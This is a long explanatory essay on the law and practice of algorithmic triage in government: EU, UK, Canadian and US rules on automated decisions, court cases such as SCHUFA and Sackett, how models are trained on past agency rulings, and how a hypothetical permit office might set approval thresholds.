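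In the leading case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether calculating a credit score could itself be an automated decision. A German bank customer, whom the court calls OQ, failed to get a loan after the lender received a negative report from SCHUFA, a company that scores how likely people are to repay. OQ asked SCHUFA for her data. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said its clients made the actual decisions.

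The court held that a score could itself be a decision under Article 22. The article applies if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effect on the person is serious enough. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include a probability, and the calculation was plainly automated. The effect was serious because, as the German court had found, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Where a third party "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the score is the decision. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if the score were only a preparatory step, because SCHUFA would not have to explain it to OQ, and the bank, which was required to explain it, wouldn't have the information.

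Lawyers had also disagreed over whether Article 22 prohibits automated decisions or only gives people a right they can invoke. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) treats the ruling as settling that dispute in favour of a prohibition with exceptions. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with explicit consent, or authorised by a law that protects the person. A public agency will nearly always need the third, because an applicant who needs a permit is hardly free to withhold consent. Under the ruling, the law must at least let people get a human to intervene, put their side and contest the result, and it must require measures against errors and discrimination.

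Suppose the shoreline office is in an EU country, and an official signs every refusal while seeing the model's score. Of 1,000 applications that score below 0.10, officials refuse 990, which looks like "almost all cases". As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, SCHUFA's score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' behaviour, so the office's own statistics could become evidence against it.

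But a high concurrence rate, the share of cases in which the official and the model agree, is weaker evidence of influence here than it was against SCHUFA. SCHUFA's score predicts whether a borrower will repay, so if banks almost always act in line with it, they probably rely on it. The shoreline model predicts what officials will do, so they would agree with it most of the time even if they never saw the score. The court's phrase "draws strongly" refers to influence, which agreement alone doesn't measure.

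Comparing decisions made with and without the score would show how much it influences officials. Suppose a model recommends refusing 1,000 files, and officials refuse 990 of them when they can see the score but 940 when they can't. Assuming the score never changes a refusal into an approval, it changes the result in 50 of the 60 files where unaided officials disagree with the model, which are the only files where it could have made a difference. An office that knew this would have trouble arguing that its officials were only taking the score into account. If officials refused 940 with or without the score, the office would have a good defence, though no court is bound to reason in these terms.

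The office could also point out that SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas the office holds both the score and the file and can explain both. That answers the court's concern about a gap in information, but not its concern that organisations could avoid Article 22 by calling a score preparatory. In the AMAS case, one of the national disputes that Mike examines, Austria's highest administrative court faced the issue two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling. The Austrian employment service had planned to sort job seekers into three groups by their predicted chances of finding work, and counsellors could change the grouping. The court held that the prediction could still fall under Article 22, depending on how heavily the counsellors relied on it, and sent the case back for findings on that reliance.

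Approving by default doesn't exempt an agency from Article 22 either, because the article covers decisions with legal effects, whether or not those effects are bad. On a literal reading, an EU version of Ruiz's permit would be unlawful unless a statute authorised it. The Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so it doesn't matter that Ruiz won't complain. But if officials go on to both approve and refuse many applications with middling scores, the score hasn't decided the result, and an applicant would have to argue that the wait itself affected her significantly.

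### What the official has to do

If the law requires human involvement, the lawyer must next work out how much the person has to do. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had already issued guidance under the older law. It expected reviewers to weigh a system's recommendation against the other information they have, and to have the authority and competence to reject it. Routinely applying recommendations did not count as meaningful involvement.

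The same act reduced the consequences of failing the test. Except when a decision uses sensitive data such as health records, British agencies may now make significant decisions automatically if they tell people about them and let them respond, have a human intervene and contest the result. A British shoreline office could therefore approve Ruiz's dock by default on those conditions. It could not claim that its officials were involved because they sample some permits afterwards, since the test is about involvement in making the decision and no official took part in making hers.

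Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, requires more human involvement when the stakes are higher. A department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places its system at one of four levels. At the lower two, the system may decide without an official's direct involvement. At the upper two, a person must make the final decision. IRCC (2023), an assessment of one of the immigration department's tools, lists no special approval needed to operate the system, which is what the directive provides for the lower levels. The department's answer that visa triage has "little to no impact" on rights therefore matters legally, because enough answers like that keep a system at a level where no official has to decide. The department fills in the form itself, though others review it.

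US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. For high-impact uses, agencies must provide suitable human oversight, train the people who operate the system and offer human review and appeal where appropriate. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, unless they obtained a waiver. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, so having a person sign off on each decision doesn't exempt an agency. Several agencies have instead avoided the requirements by arguing that the output isn't a principal basis for the decision. The memorandum doesn't bind Ruiz's office, because it is a state office.

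The EU's AI Act has the most detailed list of what human overseers must be able to do. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a "high-risk" system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and decide in any particular situation not to use it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Apart from a special rule on biometric identification, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to use these abilities in each case, so officials who supervise a system as a whole could satisfy it.

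The reference to automation bias is unusual, since statutes rarely name a psychological tendency. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty falls mainly on providers, the organisations that build systems, and doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. It also questions how anyone could enforce a duty to enable awareness. An inspector can confirm that officials attended a training session, but not that they all still remember it after reviewing many files. If the shoreline office built its own model, it would be both the provider and the user, so it would at least control the screen design and the workload.

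No agency has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU adopted an amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act. Systems already in use by then will come under the rules if their design changes significantly, and those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the first standard for high-risk systems had only just appeared.

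DLA Piper lists migration, law enforcement and access to essential services among the Annex III areas. Dock permits don't fit any Annex III area, so a European shoreline office could run its model without having to meet Article 14. Its duties towards applicants would come from the GDPR and ordinary administrative law.

These rules mostly require that a competent person has the power to disagree with the machine. None of them sets a minimum time for a review or addresses how often reviewers disagree. Finding out whether these reviewers actually catch mistakes requires evidence that the statutes don't contain.

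### What applicants are owed

Administrative law has long protected people against officials in ways that apply equally to software. Agencies generally have to tell people about a decision, give reasons for an unfavourable one, consider the individual case and allow some form of appeal. Most of these duties are stricter for refusals than for approvals. For example, the US Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies, with a few exceptions, to state briefly why they have denied an application "in whole or in part", but doesn't require reasons for granting one.

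The words "in part" matter for triage because an approval can also be a partial denial. One default the shoreline office considered was to grant a dock and leave out the boathouse. That would be an automated refusal of the boathouse, even if the office thought of it as a quick approval, and under a rule like the federal one the applicant would be entitled to reasons. If the only reason is that officials usually refuse boathouses, the office should send the file to an official.

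The EU's Court of Justice has gone furthest in requiring explanations. Its 2025 ruling concerned a woman who had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria and wanted to know why. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* reports that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. If the company believes this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* adds that the explanation must be clear enough for people to use their other rights, in particular to ask for human intervention and to contest the result.

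This goes well beyond what agencies now tell people about triage. IRCC and the US Social Security Administration both withhold their rules because applicants might exploit them. The concern is reasonable, but the European procedure suggests a way to handle it, by letting a judge examine a secret rule without publishing it. In Canada, the 2023 assessment requires a general public description of how the system works and explanations that tell people about "relevant recourse options, where appropriate". An applicant can use that recourse to challenge a refusal, but not to find out why her file went to Tier 3, because there she has no decision to challenge.

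In British and Canadian law, the duty to consider each case takes the form of a rule against fettering discretion. An official with discretion may adopt a policy for using it, but must not follow the policy so rigidly that she stops considering individual cases. In the leading British case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a department that could give grants for new equipment had decided not to give them for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords accepted that a department with thousands of applications may need a rule of thumb, and allowed the policy as long as the department was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

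A threshold is a policy of this type. The office can approve every dock that scores 0.98 or more and still listen to the other applicants, because an official reads their files. If it refused every dock that scored below 0.10, it would stop listening to those applicants, unless they could overcome the score by raising something new. Telling officials to treat a low score as conclusive would have the same effect, even if an official signed every refusal. The office also has to listen to people other than the applicant, so a written rule sends any file with a neighbour's objection to an official.

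Learned rules are harder to reconcile with this principle than the £25 limit was. British Oxygen knew about the limit and could argue that it made no sense for a company that bought cylinders by the hundred thousand. If a model lowers Ruiz's score because of her postcode and she doesn't know that, she can't explain why the pattern shouldn't apply to her. A free-text box like the one on German tax returns would help, because applicants can describe what is unusual about their case without knowing how the model works.

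US law reaches a similar position through different reasoning. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the disability programme's grid of age, education and physical capacity. It accepted that an agency may settle general questions by rule instead of reopening them in every hearing. But claimants could present evidence about their own abilities and argue that the grid didn't fit them, and the agency had adopted the grid through a public process. A model that an agency trains in private on old files lacks both safeguards unless the agency adds them.

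### Why sorting usually escapes the courts

A person who objects to having her case sorted by an algorithm may be unable to challenge it in court. US federal courts generally review only final agency action, the step that completes the agency's decision and fixes someone's rights or obligations. Sending a file to the slow queue doesn't complete a decision or fix anyone's rights or obligations. Courts also give agencies wide freedom over whom to investigate or examine. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in executions, and the Supreme Court held that an agency's refusal to enforce is presumptively not reviewable. By similar reasoning, a person selected for a full disability review because of a score can contest the review's result but would struggle to contest the selection.

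A court reviewing a final decision may not be able to see how the case was sorted. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man challenged IRCC's refusal of his work permit application and objected to the department's use of software called Chinook. Justice Henry Brown of the Federal Court upheld the refusal. He accepted that software had assembled some of the material but found that an officer had made the decision. In his view, a court should use the record and the reasons to determine whether a decision was fair and reasonable, regardless of any use of artificial intelligence.

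The case is a poor test of triage, because Chinook isn't a decision-prediction model. The judge and the applicant both discussed it as artificial intelligence, while IRCC insists that it only displays an applicant's information in a convenient format. Still, the reasoning would apply to a Tier 3 visa applicant, who would have to show that the sorting affected the officer, using a record that may not reveal her tier. *Fair process* (2025), a thesis by the immigration lawyer Will Tao, calls this kind of difficulty a "process problem" and argues that it has distorted how judges review both the substance and the fairness of decisions. He recommends writing procedural protections into the immigration act. In Canadian Lawyer's *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools*, Tao argues that the tools are doing much of the officer's work, which is hard to reconcile with a doctrine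 under which courts review only what the officer wrote.

Courts have good reasons not to review how an agency sorts its cases. Agencies have always had to choose which file to open next. If every applicant could sue over her place in the queue, the nine shoreline officials would spend much of their time writing statements to defend it. An applicant whom the model wrongly sends to an official still gets the review that everyone got before, and she can appeal if the official makes a mistake. Ordering the agency to disclose its criteria might also help people cheat.

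But an appeal against the final decision can't give back the months that an applicant waited. Nor does it help a boater who would have objected to a default permit but never heard of it. A model also differs from a supervisor choosing the next file, because it applies the same choices to 40,000 people, much as a regulation does. These points justify letting someone challenge the model itself, but not lawsuits over individual places in a queue, where the case for leaving agencies alone is strong.

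A challenger would need evidence, and the agency controls most of it. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, argue that neither review before a system starts nor review of individual results works well under current US law. They give the example of Sunnyvale, a California city that the Clinton administration admired for running itself by performance measures. When its index fell, the city changed the weights, and it later gave up the overall measure. To prevent agencies from grading themselves in this way, Engstrom and Ho would require each agency to set aside a random set of cases for officials to decide by hand, so that a court could compare the machine's results with the officials'. The random checks in German tax law already do part of this.

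The EU's Court of Justice has reviewed an entire system for sorting airline passengers. Under an EU directive, airlines pass passengers' data to national units, which compare it with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria" for spotting terrorists and serious criminals. La Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian organisation, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. In 2022 the court let the directive stand but interpreted it narrowly, and required a person to review each match individually. It also excluded machine learning that can change the criteria or their weights without human involvement. The court reasoned that a passenger might have no effective way to challenge being picked out if nobody could tell why the program had done so.

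Statewatch argues that the ruling will cause problems for ETIAS, the EU's planned travel authorisation, if the system uses AI to identify risks. The extent of the problems depends on the kind of AI. The court's objection to self-changing criteria wouldn't cover rules like Canada's, which software learned once and people then read, approved and fixed in place. A neural network that retrained itself every night would clearly fail. An unexplainable network that was never retrained would avoid this objection, but a traveller still couldn't find out why it had flagged her.

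La Ligue des droits humains has since brought a case about ETIAS itself, and the case was pending before the court in April 2026. It concerns Belgium's definition of a security risk, which extends to threats to public order and to a country's international relations. The court has to decide whether a definition this broad is compatible with the principle that authorities may collect personal data only for specific purposes. A ruling against Belgium could narrow what officials may screen travellers for. Frontex has also complained that the European Commission still hasn't provided data protection guidance that was due in 2024.

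The long delay to ETIAS may also change which AI rules apply to it. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the AI Act gives the AI components of the EU's large databases until 31 December 2030 to comply, but only if they are in service before 2 August 2027. The EU had planned to launch ETIAS at the end of 2026 but has postponed it. If it launches after the August 2027 cutoff, any AI in it will lose the extra three years.

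## Training a model on past decisions

Suppose the legislature amends the shoreline act, borrowing from the German tax code, to let the office build its model. The office has about 400,000 closed files from the past ten years. Training the model on them might take only hours, but staff will spend months deciding what it should learn from, and most of the serious mistakes happen at that stage.

The best-documented example comes from American water law. The Clean Water Act of 1972 protects the "waters of the United States" without listing them, so a landowner who wants to build a warehouse beside a marsh may not know whether the act covers the marsh. She can ask the US Army Corps of Engineers for an approved jurisdictional determination, a legally binding ruling on that question. Corps engineers study maps, aerial photographs and any material from the applicant's consultant, and they visit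 about half of the sites. If they rule that the act covers the marsh, she may need a permit to build. The ruling lasts five years, and she can appeal it.

University researchers have trained two models to predict these rulings. Greenhill's 2024 model was trained on about 150,000 of them. *Deep Learning Projects Jurisdiction of New and Proposed Clean Water Act Regulation* (Greenhill, Walker and Shapiro, 2026) presents a successor trained on 202,295. The Corps still makes every determination itself. *Scalable Regulatory Machine-Learning Framework for U.S. Water Resources*, a University of California page offering the 2024 model for licensing, suggests that the model could handle routine screening for the Corps but names no agency that uses it.

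### Choosing files and labels

The shoreline office first has to choose which past files to train the model on. Some applicants withdrew before a decision, a few because they had sold the cabin and others because an official warned them that the dock was too long. Leaving out all the withdrawals would give the model too few applications that were likely to be refused, while counting them all as refusals would mislabel some whose docks may have been acceptable. Reading a few hundred of these files would show which mistake is worse.

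The archive also has few obvious cases, because landowners ask the Corps for a ruling when they are unsure. It has few rulings on the middle of the Great Lakes or the tops of desert mountains, for example. Greenhill and colleagues added invented examples, about 1,000 of each type, marking points in large rivers as regulated and points along the ridges that divide one river system from another as unregulated. The Corps had made 69 rulings at such ridge sites and found none of them regulated. The additions improved accuracy on real rulings by two to three percentage points during development, apparently because the clear cases helped the model recognise the unclear ones.

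Next, staff define the label. Suppose an official refused a dock in May and her supervisor reversed the decision in August. The August decision is the better label, because a model trained on decisions that were later reversed would repeat mistakes the office has already corrected.

Some agencies could instead train a model on auditors' findings, which are probably closer to what the law requires than the original decisions are. In *Using artificial intelligence to identify administrative errors in unemployment insurance* (2022), Young, Himmelreich and colleagues trained seven models on 16 years of US Department of Labor audits to find claims that states had decided wrongly. But an agency audits only some cases, and some kinds of error are rare among them. All seven models did relatively poorly at finding underpayments, which include benefits that a state wrongly refused. Giving underpayments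 more weight in training helped the best model find them but made it worse on the other claims.

Whichever decision the office chooses, it must have been recorded correctly. Government staff copy the Corps's rulings by hand from documents into the database used to train the water models. Greenhill and colleagues compared the database with the documents they could obtain and found that the results differed in 3.4% of cases.

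That error rate would make the shoreline office's plan unworkable. Suppose clerks had entered the wrong result in a random 3.4% of files. The records would then show refusals for 3.4% of the docks that every official would approve, and a model calibrated to those records would never score a dock above 0.966. No application, including Ruiz's, could reach the 0.98 threshold. The office would have to correct its records before it could decide any application by default.

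### Removing what came later

Ruiz's closed file contains more than she sent in March, including a permit number. Only approved docks get one, so a model trained on this field would predict past decisions almost perfectly but be useless on a new application, which has no number yet. Machine learning researchers call this problem leakage.

Old files often contain information added after the application arrived, which can be hard to spot. For example, officials order a site inspection when they have doubts about a proposed dock, so a file with an inspection report is more likely to end in refusal. A model could learn this pattern from the archive. But new applications never have inspection reports, so the model would slightly underestimate their chance of refusal. To prevent this, staff have to rebuild each old file as it stood on the day it arrived.

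Greenhill's 2024 model uses 34 layers of data about each site, including aerial photographs and maps of streams, soils, wetlands and climate. The photographs and land-cover maps show buildings, so the researchers used the latest survey made before each ruling. A later photograph might show a finished car park, which would suggest that the Corps had let the developer build.

Removing later information also removes evidence that officials relied on. In northeast Ohio, a Corps engineer visiting the site of a planned sand and gravel plant found small drainage channels, possibly hidden from above by trees, that connected to protected waters, and he concluded that the act covered the site. The model doesn't have the findings from such visits or the consultants' reports, so it must predict the ruling from less evidence than the engineer had. Ruiz's office has an easier problem, because its officials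 mostly decide from the form and the drawing.

### Keeping near-copies apart

The office can't test the model on the files it learned from, because a model can do well on those by memorising them. Model builders usually divide the files into three sets. The model learns from the training set, the builders adjust its settings using the validation set, and they measure its performance once on the test set. In both water studies, the intended split was 80%, 10% and 10%.

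A random split would be a mistake, however. Suppose a developer applied for 30 docks along one shore, using the same drawing for each, and one official approved them all in an afternoon. A random split would put about 24 of them in the training set and three in the test set. The model could get those three right by matching the drawing, and the office would overestimate how well the model handles unfamiliar docks.

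The water data contain many such cases, since one building project may involve several ponds and ditches that the same engineer rules on at the same time. Greenhill therefore kept all rulings from one project in the same set, along with any whose aerial images overlapped. The average group of overlapping images held 3.67 rulings, and the largest held 244. The 2026 model's developers also kept overlapping images together.

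The shoreline office should also keep its most recent year of files out of training and use them to test the model. The office will use the model on next year's applications, and a test that mixes files from all ten years can't show how accurate the model is on cases newer than its training data.

### Training, and the 2024 results

The 2024 model is a ResNet-18, a standard neural network for recognising images. During training, the network gives each site a score between 0 and 1, and a program compares the scores with the Corps's rulings. It then adjusts the network's millions of internal weights to reduce the error, and repeats this with the next batch of sites.

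On 15,970 test rulings, the model was right 79% of the time. The Corps had found 35% of these sites regulated, so a model that always predicted "not regulated" would have been right 65% of the time. The model's accuracy was 90% on more than half of the sites and 95% on about a quarter of them. For triage, this variation matters more than the average, because an agency could use the predictions for the quarter with 95% accuracy and leave the rest to engineers.

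The model was less accurate on sites that engineers visited than on those they judged from their desks, but it improved more on the baseline of always answering "no". It was right about 82% of the desk cases. The Corps regulated only 26% of those, so always answering "no" would have scored 74%, 8 points below the model. For visited sites, the model scored 74% and the baseline would have scored 54%, a difference of 20 points.

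*White House Rule on Clean Water Act in 2020 Dramatically Deregulated Waters*, an article by the researchers in *Resources*, estimates that the tool could save over $1 billion a year in permitting costs. Their published calculation doesn't support that figure. Greenhill's slides put the savings at $209 million to $1.6 billion "over our sample", which covers nearly seven years, or roughly $31 million to $240 million a year. The calculation multiplies the number of rulings where the model is at least 95% accurate (about 41,900, or 27% of the total) by $5,000 to $39,000 per ruling. A summary from the US National Institutes of Health puts the savings at hundreds of millions a year, which only the top of the range supports.

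The cost per ruling is also a guess, because the researchers knew of no estimate for a ruling and used the government's estimate for a permit instead. They think a ruling may cost more, and they left out other ways the model could save money. But the 2026 dataset has about five rulings per project. If a project needs only one permit, applying the permit cost to every ruling counts the same expense several times.

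### Turning scores into probabilities

The 2026 model has two branches. One is again a ResNet-18, which takes 29 layers of images and maps covering a square about 308 metres on each side. The other takes 89 columns of table data, such as the state, the Corps district and the legal rule in force. A small network combines the two branches, so the model can learn, for example, that a stream matters more in one district than in another. The researchers trained the model first on rulings under all the rules and then fine-tuned it on one rule at a time.

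Its raw scores were poorly calibrated, which is common for neural networks. Greenhill and colleagues corrected them with isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with the rate observed among cases with similar scores, while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Suppose shoreline officials approved 84% of the files with a raw score of 0.90, 81% of those at 0.92 and 93% of those at 0.94. The approval rate drops between the first two groups, so the method merges them. If the two groups are the same size, files in both get a probability of 0.825, and files in the third get 0.93. The method turns the scores into approval probabilities but barely changes the order of the files.

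The researchers measured the improvement with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, coded as 1 or 0. If Ruiz's dock has a predicted approval probability of 0.98 and an official approves it, the gap is 0.02, which squares to 0.0004. If the official refuses it, the squared gap is 0.96. Lower scores are better, and calibration reduced the water model's score from 0.178 to 0.148. The calibrated score is a modest achievement if it is for the current rule, as the study's main results are. The Corps regulates 19.7% of sites under that rule, so giving every site a probability of 0.197 would score 0.158.

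Greenhill and colleagues fitted the correction on the training set. The shoreline office would do better to fit it on files left out of training. A model tends to be overconfident about cases it was trained on, and a correction based on them may leave some of that overconfidence. It makes sense to choose the probability at which a file goes to an official only after making the correction.

### Predicting decisions under a new rule

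A model trained on old decisions can become unreliable when the law changes. The definition of protected waters has changed repeatedly over the past decade. In *Sackett v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2023), the Supreme Court narrowed the definition to waters with a continuous surface connection to navigable ones. At first, the Corps had made no decisions under *Sackett*, so there were no examples for training a model on the new definition.

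Greenhill and colleagues responded by relabelling rulings made under an earlier rule. They worked out which would come out differently under the new rule, changed those labels, and trained a model on the result. The 2024 study had considered doing this with rulings made under a broad rule based on a 2006 Supreme Court case. It rejected the idea because, in several categories of water, *Sackett* removed protection from some waters but not others, and the old records didn't show which.

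The 2026 study started instead from a narrower rule that applied in 2020 and 2021. The researchers concluded from the *Sackett* opinion that only two of that rule's categories had lost protection: wetlands cut off from protected waters by an artificial structure, such as a dike, and those cut off by a natural feature. They changed every "yes" in those categories to "no". To show that they hadn't looked at later decisions, they recorded these changes in an external email in June 2023, before the government announced its own version of the rule.

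The two categories make up only about 1% of the rulings under the 2020 rule. Most of the forecast's accuracy therefore probably comes from the 99% of labels that the researchers did not change, and the method might do worse after a reform that affected a larger share of rulings.

They tested the forecast on 2,777 rulings that the Corps later made under *Sackett*. Their main measure is the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen site that the Corps found regulated than to a randomly chosen site that it found unregulated, counting a tie as half. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

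The advance forecast had an AUC of 0.693, compared with 0.512 for the better of two maps that experts use. That map counts a wetland as regulated if it touches a mapped stream that flows for all or part of the year. A model trained on actual *Sackett* rulings scored 0.691, so waiting for real decisions brought no benefit on this measure. All three scores are well below the 0.81 to 0.86 that the trained model achieved under older rules. The researchers suggest that the model has fewer examples to learn from because the Corps finds so few sites regulated under *Sackett*.

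The comparison is a little unfair to the map, which gives only a yes or no and therefore ties on most pairs. If the forecast were also reduced to a yes or no, at the cut-off the researchers used to count its hits and misses, its AUC would be about 0.59. That is still higher than the map's 0.512, but the lead is less than half as large as before.

The study also correctly describes the forecast as 65 times more likely than the other expert map to identify a regulated site. The ratio is this large because that map found only about two of the 547 regulated sites in the test. The forecast found about 143 and missed about 404.

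The forecast was right 80.2% of the time. A model that always answered "not regulated" would have been right 80.3% of the time, because the Corps found that share of sites unregulated. But giving every site the same answer can't help anyone decide which ones deserve an engineer's attention, and such a model has an AUC of 0.5.

A model can be useful even if it is no more accurate than always predicting the same result. The shoreline office's officials approve 90% of applications, so always predicting approval is right 90% of the time. Suppose the model gives 24,000 files a 0.98 probability of approval and the other 16,000 a probability of 0.78. Since approval is the more likely result for every file, the model also predicts approval every time and is right 90% of the time. But its AUC is about 0.77, and its probabilities separate the 24,000 files that hardly need an official from the rest.

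The law may soon change again. According to EPA, the current rule is a January 2023 definition that EPA and the Army amended that September to follow *Sackett*, although litigation has left some states with a different version. In November 2025, the two agencies proposed a narrower definition, which drew about 220,000 comments. EPA's *Updated Definition of “Waters of the United States”* (2026), signed in September, adds new options for two key terms, and the agencies took comments on it until 10 October.

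Relabelling would work better for some possible definitions than for others. The agencies sought comment on protecting only streams that flow all year. Under the 2020 rule, the Corps recorded those streams separately from seasonal ones, so researchers could relabel the seasonal streams as unprotected. The agencies also sought comment on requiring a minimum number of days of flow, such as 90, but the old categories don't show how many days a stream flows.

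EPA and the Army plan to estimate the new rule's effects with maps, and Greenhill and colleagues report that the agencies have dismissed using past rulings for this. In EPA's announcement (2026), Adam Telle, the Army official responsible for the Corps, promised to implement the final rule "using technology like never before", but he didn't mention a specific model.

### Sorting written tips

Many agencies receive text rather than maps and measurements. EPA has a public tipline for reports of pollution. If the sender marks the violation as intentional or ticks certain high-risk features on the form, the tip goes to the Criminal Division; otherwise it goes to the Civil Division. A desk officer then reads it and can keep it, discard it or pass it to the other division. The form sends 84% of tips to the Criminal Division, though only 19% belong there.

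Majumder, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Not Your Typical Government Tipline*, worked with EPA on a replacement. They had 19,109 old tips: 12,958 that ended up with the Civil Division, 4,780 with the Criminal Division, and 1,371 that officers had marked irrelevant. They fine-tuned two copies of Mistral-7B, a small language model, on the senders' own words. The first copy filters out irrelevant tips, and the second assigns each remaining tip to one of the two divisions. A Llama model sorted the tips about as well, but the researchers chose Mistral because its probabilities were better calibrated.

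They then tested the system on past tips, weighted to match the mix that arrives in a year. The system sent 82.4% of them to the right place, compared with 31.8% for the form. With the system, the Criminal Division would receive 1,132 tips a year instead of 4,399.

The form is easy to beat on this measure because it cannot reject a tip, so it is wrong about the 31.4% that are irrelevant. Sending every tip to the Civil Division would also beat the form, since it would be right 49.4% of the time. But the form sends 98.5% of criminal matters straight to the Criminal Division, while the language model sends only 79.2%. The fairest comparison sets the model to send the same share of criminal matters there as the form does. At that setting, 41.7% of the tips that reach the Criminal Division belong there, up from 22.5% with the form. This gain is smaller than the headline result suggests, but officers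 would still waste much less time.

The sorting model's mistakes cause delay, because a desk officer still reads the tip and can pass it on. The filter's mistakes are worse, because nobody reads the tips it discards. The filter would discard about 100 relevant tips a year. The researchers read 159 tips that it had wrongly discarded in testing, judging by the officers' labels. Thirteen were real criminal matters, including complaints from whistleblowers. Of the 146 labelled civil, only 12 seemed to contain anything EPA could act on. Most of the others were about conspiracy theories or quarrels between neighbours, or made no sense. In many of these cases, the filter's decision was arguably better than the officer's label.

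Another weakness of the dataset is that the irrelevant tips date from 2023 and 2024, while the relevant ones date from 2018 to 2023. The filter could have learned partly to recognise the period, perhaps from references to news events, which would make it do better in tests than on new tips. A trial on incoming tips would settle this, and Majumder and colleagues recommend a field trial as future work.

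### What past decisions can't teach

Disagreement among officials limits how accurate any model can be. In the US disability programme, GAO estimated in 2017 that a typical claimant's chance of winning at a hearing could differ by up to 46 percentage points depending on the judge.

Suppose two judges each hear half of a large group of similar claims. One awards benefits in 73% of them and the other in 27%, so claimants win half the time. A model without data on which judge will hear a claim can't predict more than 50% of the decisions correctly, however much data it has on the claimant's health. In general, if officials approve a share p of files with the same inputs, a model's best possible accuracy on them is p or 1 − p, whichever is larger.

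Adding the judge's name to the model's inputs would raise the limit to 73%. Including the name makes sense for a lawyer who wants to know her client's chances, but not for a default decision, where no judge has the case and the agency would have to choose whose habits to apply. The shoreline office should leave its officials' names out. Its predictions will be less accurate, but files on which officials disagree will get middling scores, and an official will decide them.

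Calibration does not protect against mistakes that officials share, such as measuring docks from the water's edge. The Corps data contain a subtler version of this problem. Corps engineers are less likely to visit sites far from a district office, and they find fewer regulated waters when they work from a desk. This is partly because they save visits for complex cases, but visits also reveal streams that don't show in photographs. Both water models use distance to the district office as an input, so they can learn that remote land is less likely to contain protected water, when sometimes the only difference is that no engineer visited the site.

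In the Corps's records, the share of sites found to be regulated also changes sharply at some district boundaries. Greenhill asked policymakers why and got no single clear answer, though some districts have their own guidance for local terrain. The district is an appropriate input for predicting the Corps's decisions, because those decisions are binding even when districts differ. If an agency used the model to decide cases by default, the differences would be harder to notice, because they would no longer depend on anyone's judgement.

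Refusals leave a different gap in the records. The file for a dock refused in 2019 has a label, but it can't show whether the dock would have blocked any boats, because nobody built it. If officials have been too cautious about narrow channels for ten years, the archive contains no examples of harmless docks in those channels, and the model will keep predicting refusal. Wrong approvals are easier to discover, because someone eventually complains about them.

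Instead of asking for a binding ruling, a landowner can get a preliminary determination from the Corps and go ahead as if the act covered her land. The Corps never decides whether the act applies in these cases, so the 2024 study didn't train its model on the roughly 101,000 it had data on. The model estimated that only 40% to 50% of the sites were regulated. If that is right, many landowners may be applying for permits they don't need, but there are no rulings to check the estimate against.

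The shoreline office will create a similar gap once it starts issuing permits by default. Ruiz's file will record an approval that no official made. A new model trained on such files would partly learn to copy the old one, so staff will have to leave those files out of the training data. The office will then have no recent labels for the easiest 60% of cases unless officials continue to decide some of them by hand.

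## Setting thresholds and dividing officials' time

The shoreline office has set its threshold at 0.98. The director can check whether that is right by comparing the effort a review takes with the harm a wrong default causes.

Let p be the probability that an official would approve a file, c the cost of a full review and W the cost of a wrong default. If the office reviews the file, it pays c. If it approves the file by default, it pays nothing when an official would have approved it too, and W when an official would have refused it. The chance of a refusal is 1 − p, so the default costs (1 − p)W on average. It is cheaper than a review when

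(1 − p)W < c, which is the same as p > 1 − c/W.

The threshold is therefore 1 − c/W. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so a better model doesn't change the threshold, though it may put more files above it. The rule needs calibrated probabilities. If officials would approve only 96% of the files that score 0.98, a default at that threshold costs twice what the director thinks.

### An agency with 100,000 applications

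A hypothetical agency receives 100,000 permit applications a year. A full review costs $40, and the agency estimates that a wrong default costs $2,000. The threshold is therefore 1 − 40/2,000, or 0.98.

Suppose 45,000 applications pass, with an average p of 0.993. Officials would have refused about 0.7% of them, so the agency should expect 315 wrong defaults, costing $630,000. Reviewing the 45,000 files would have cost $1.8 million. The agency saves a net $1.17 million if audits after launch confirm the error rate.

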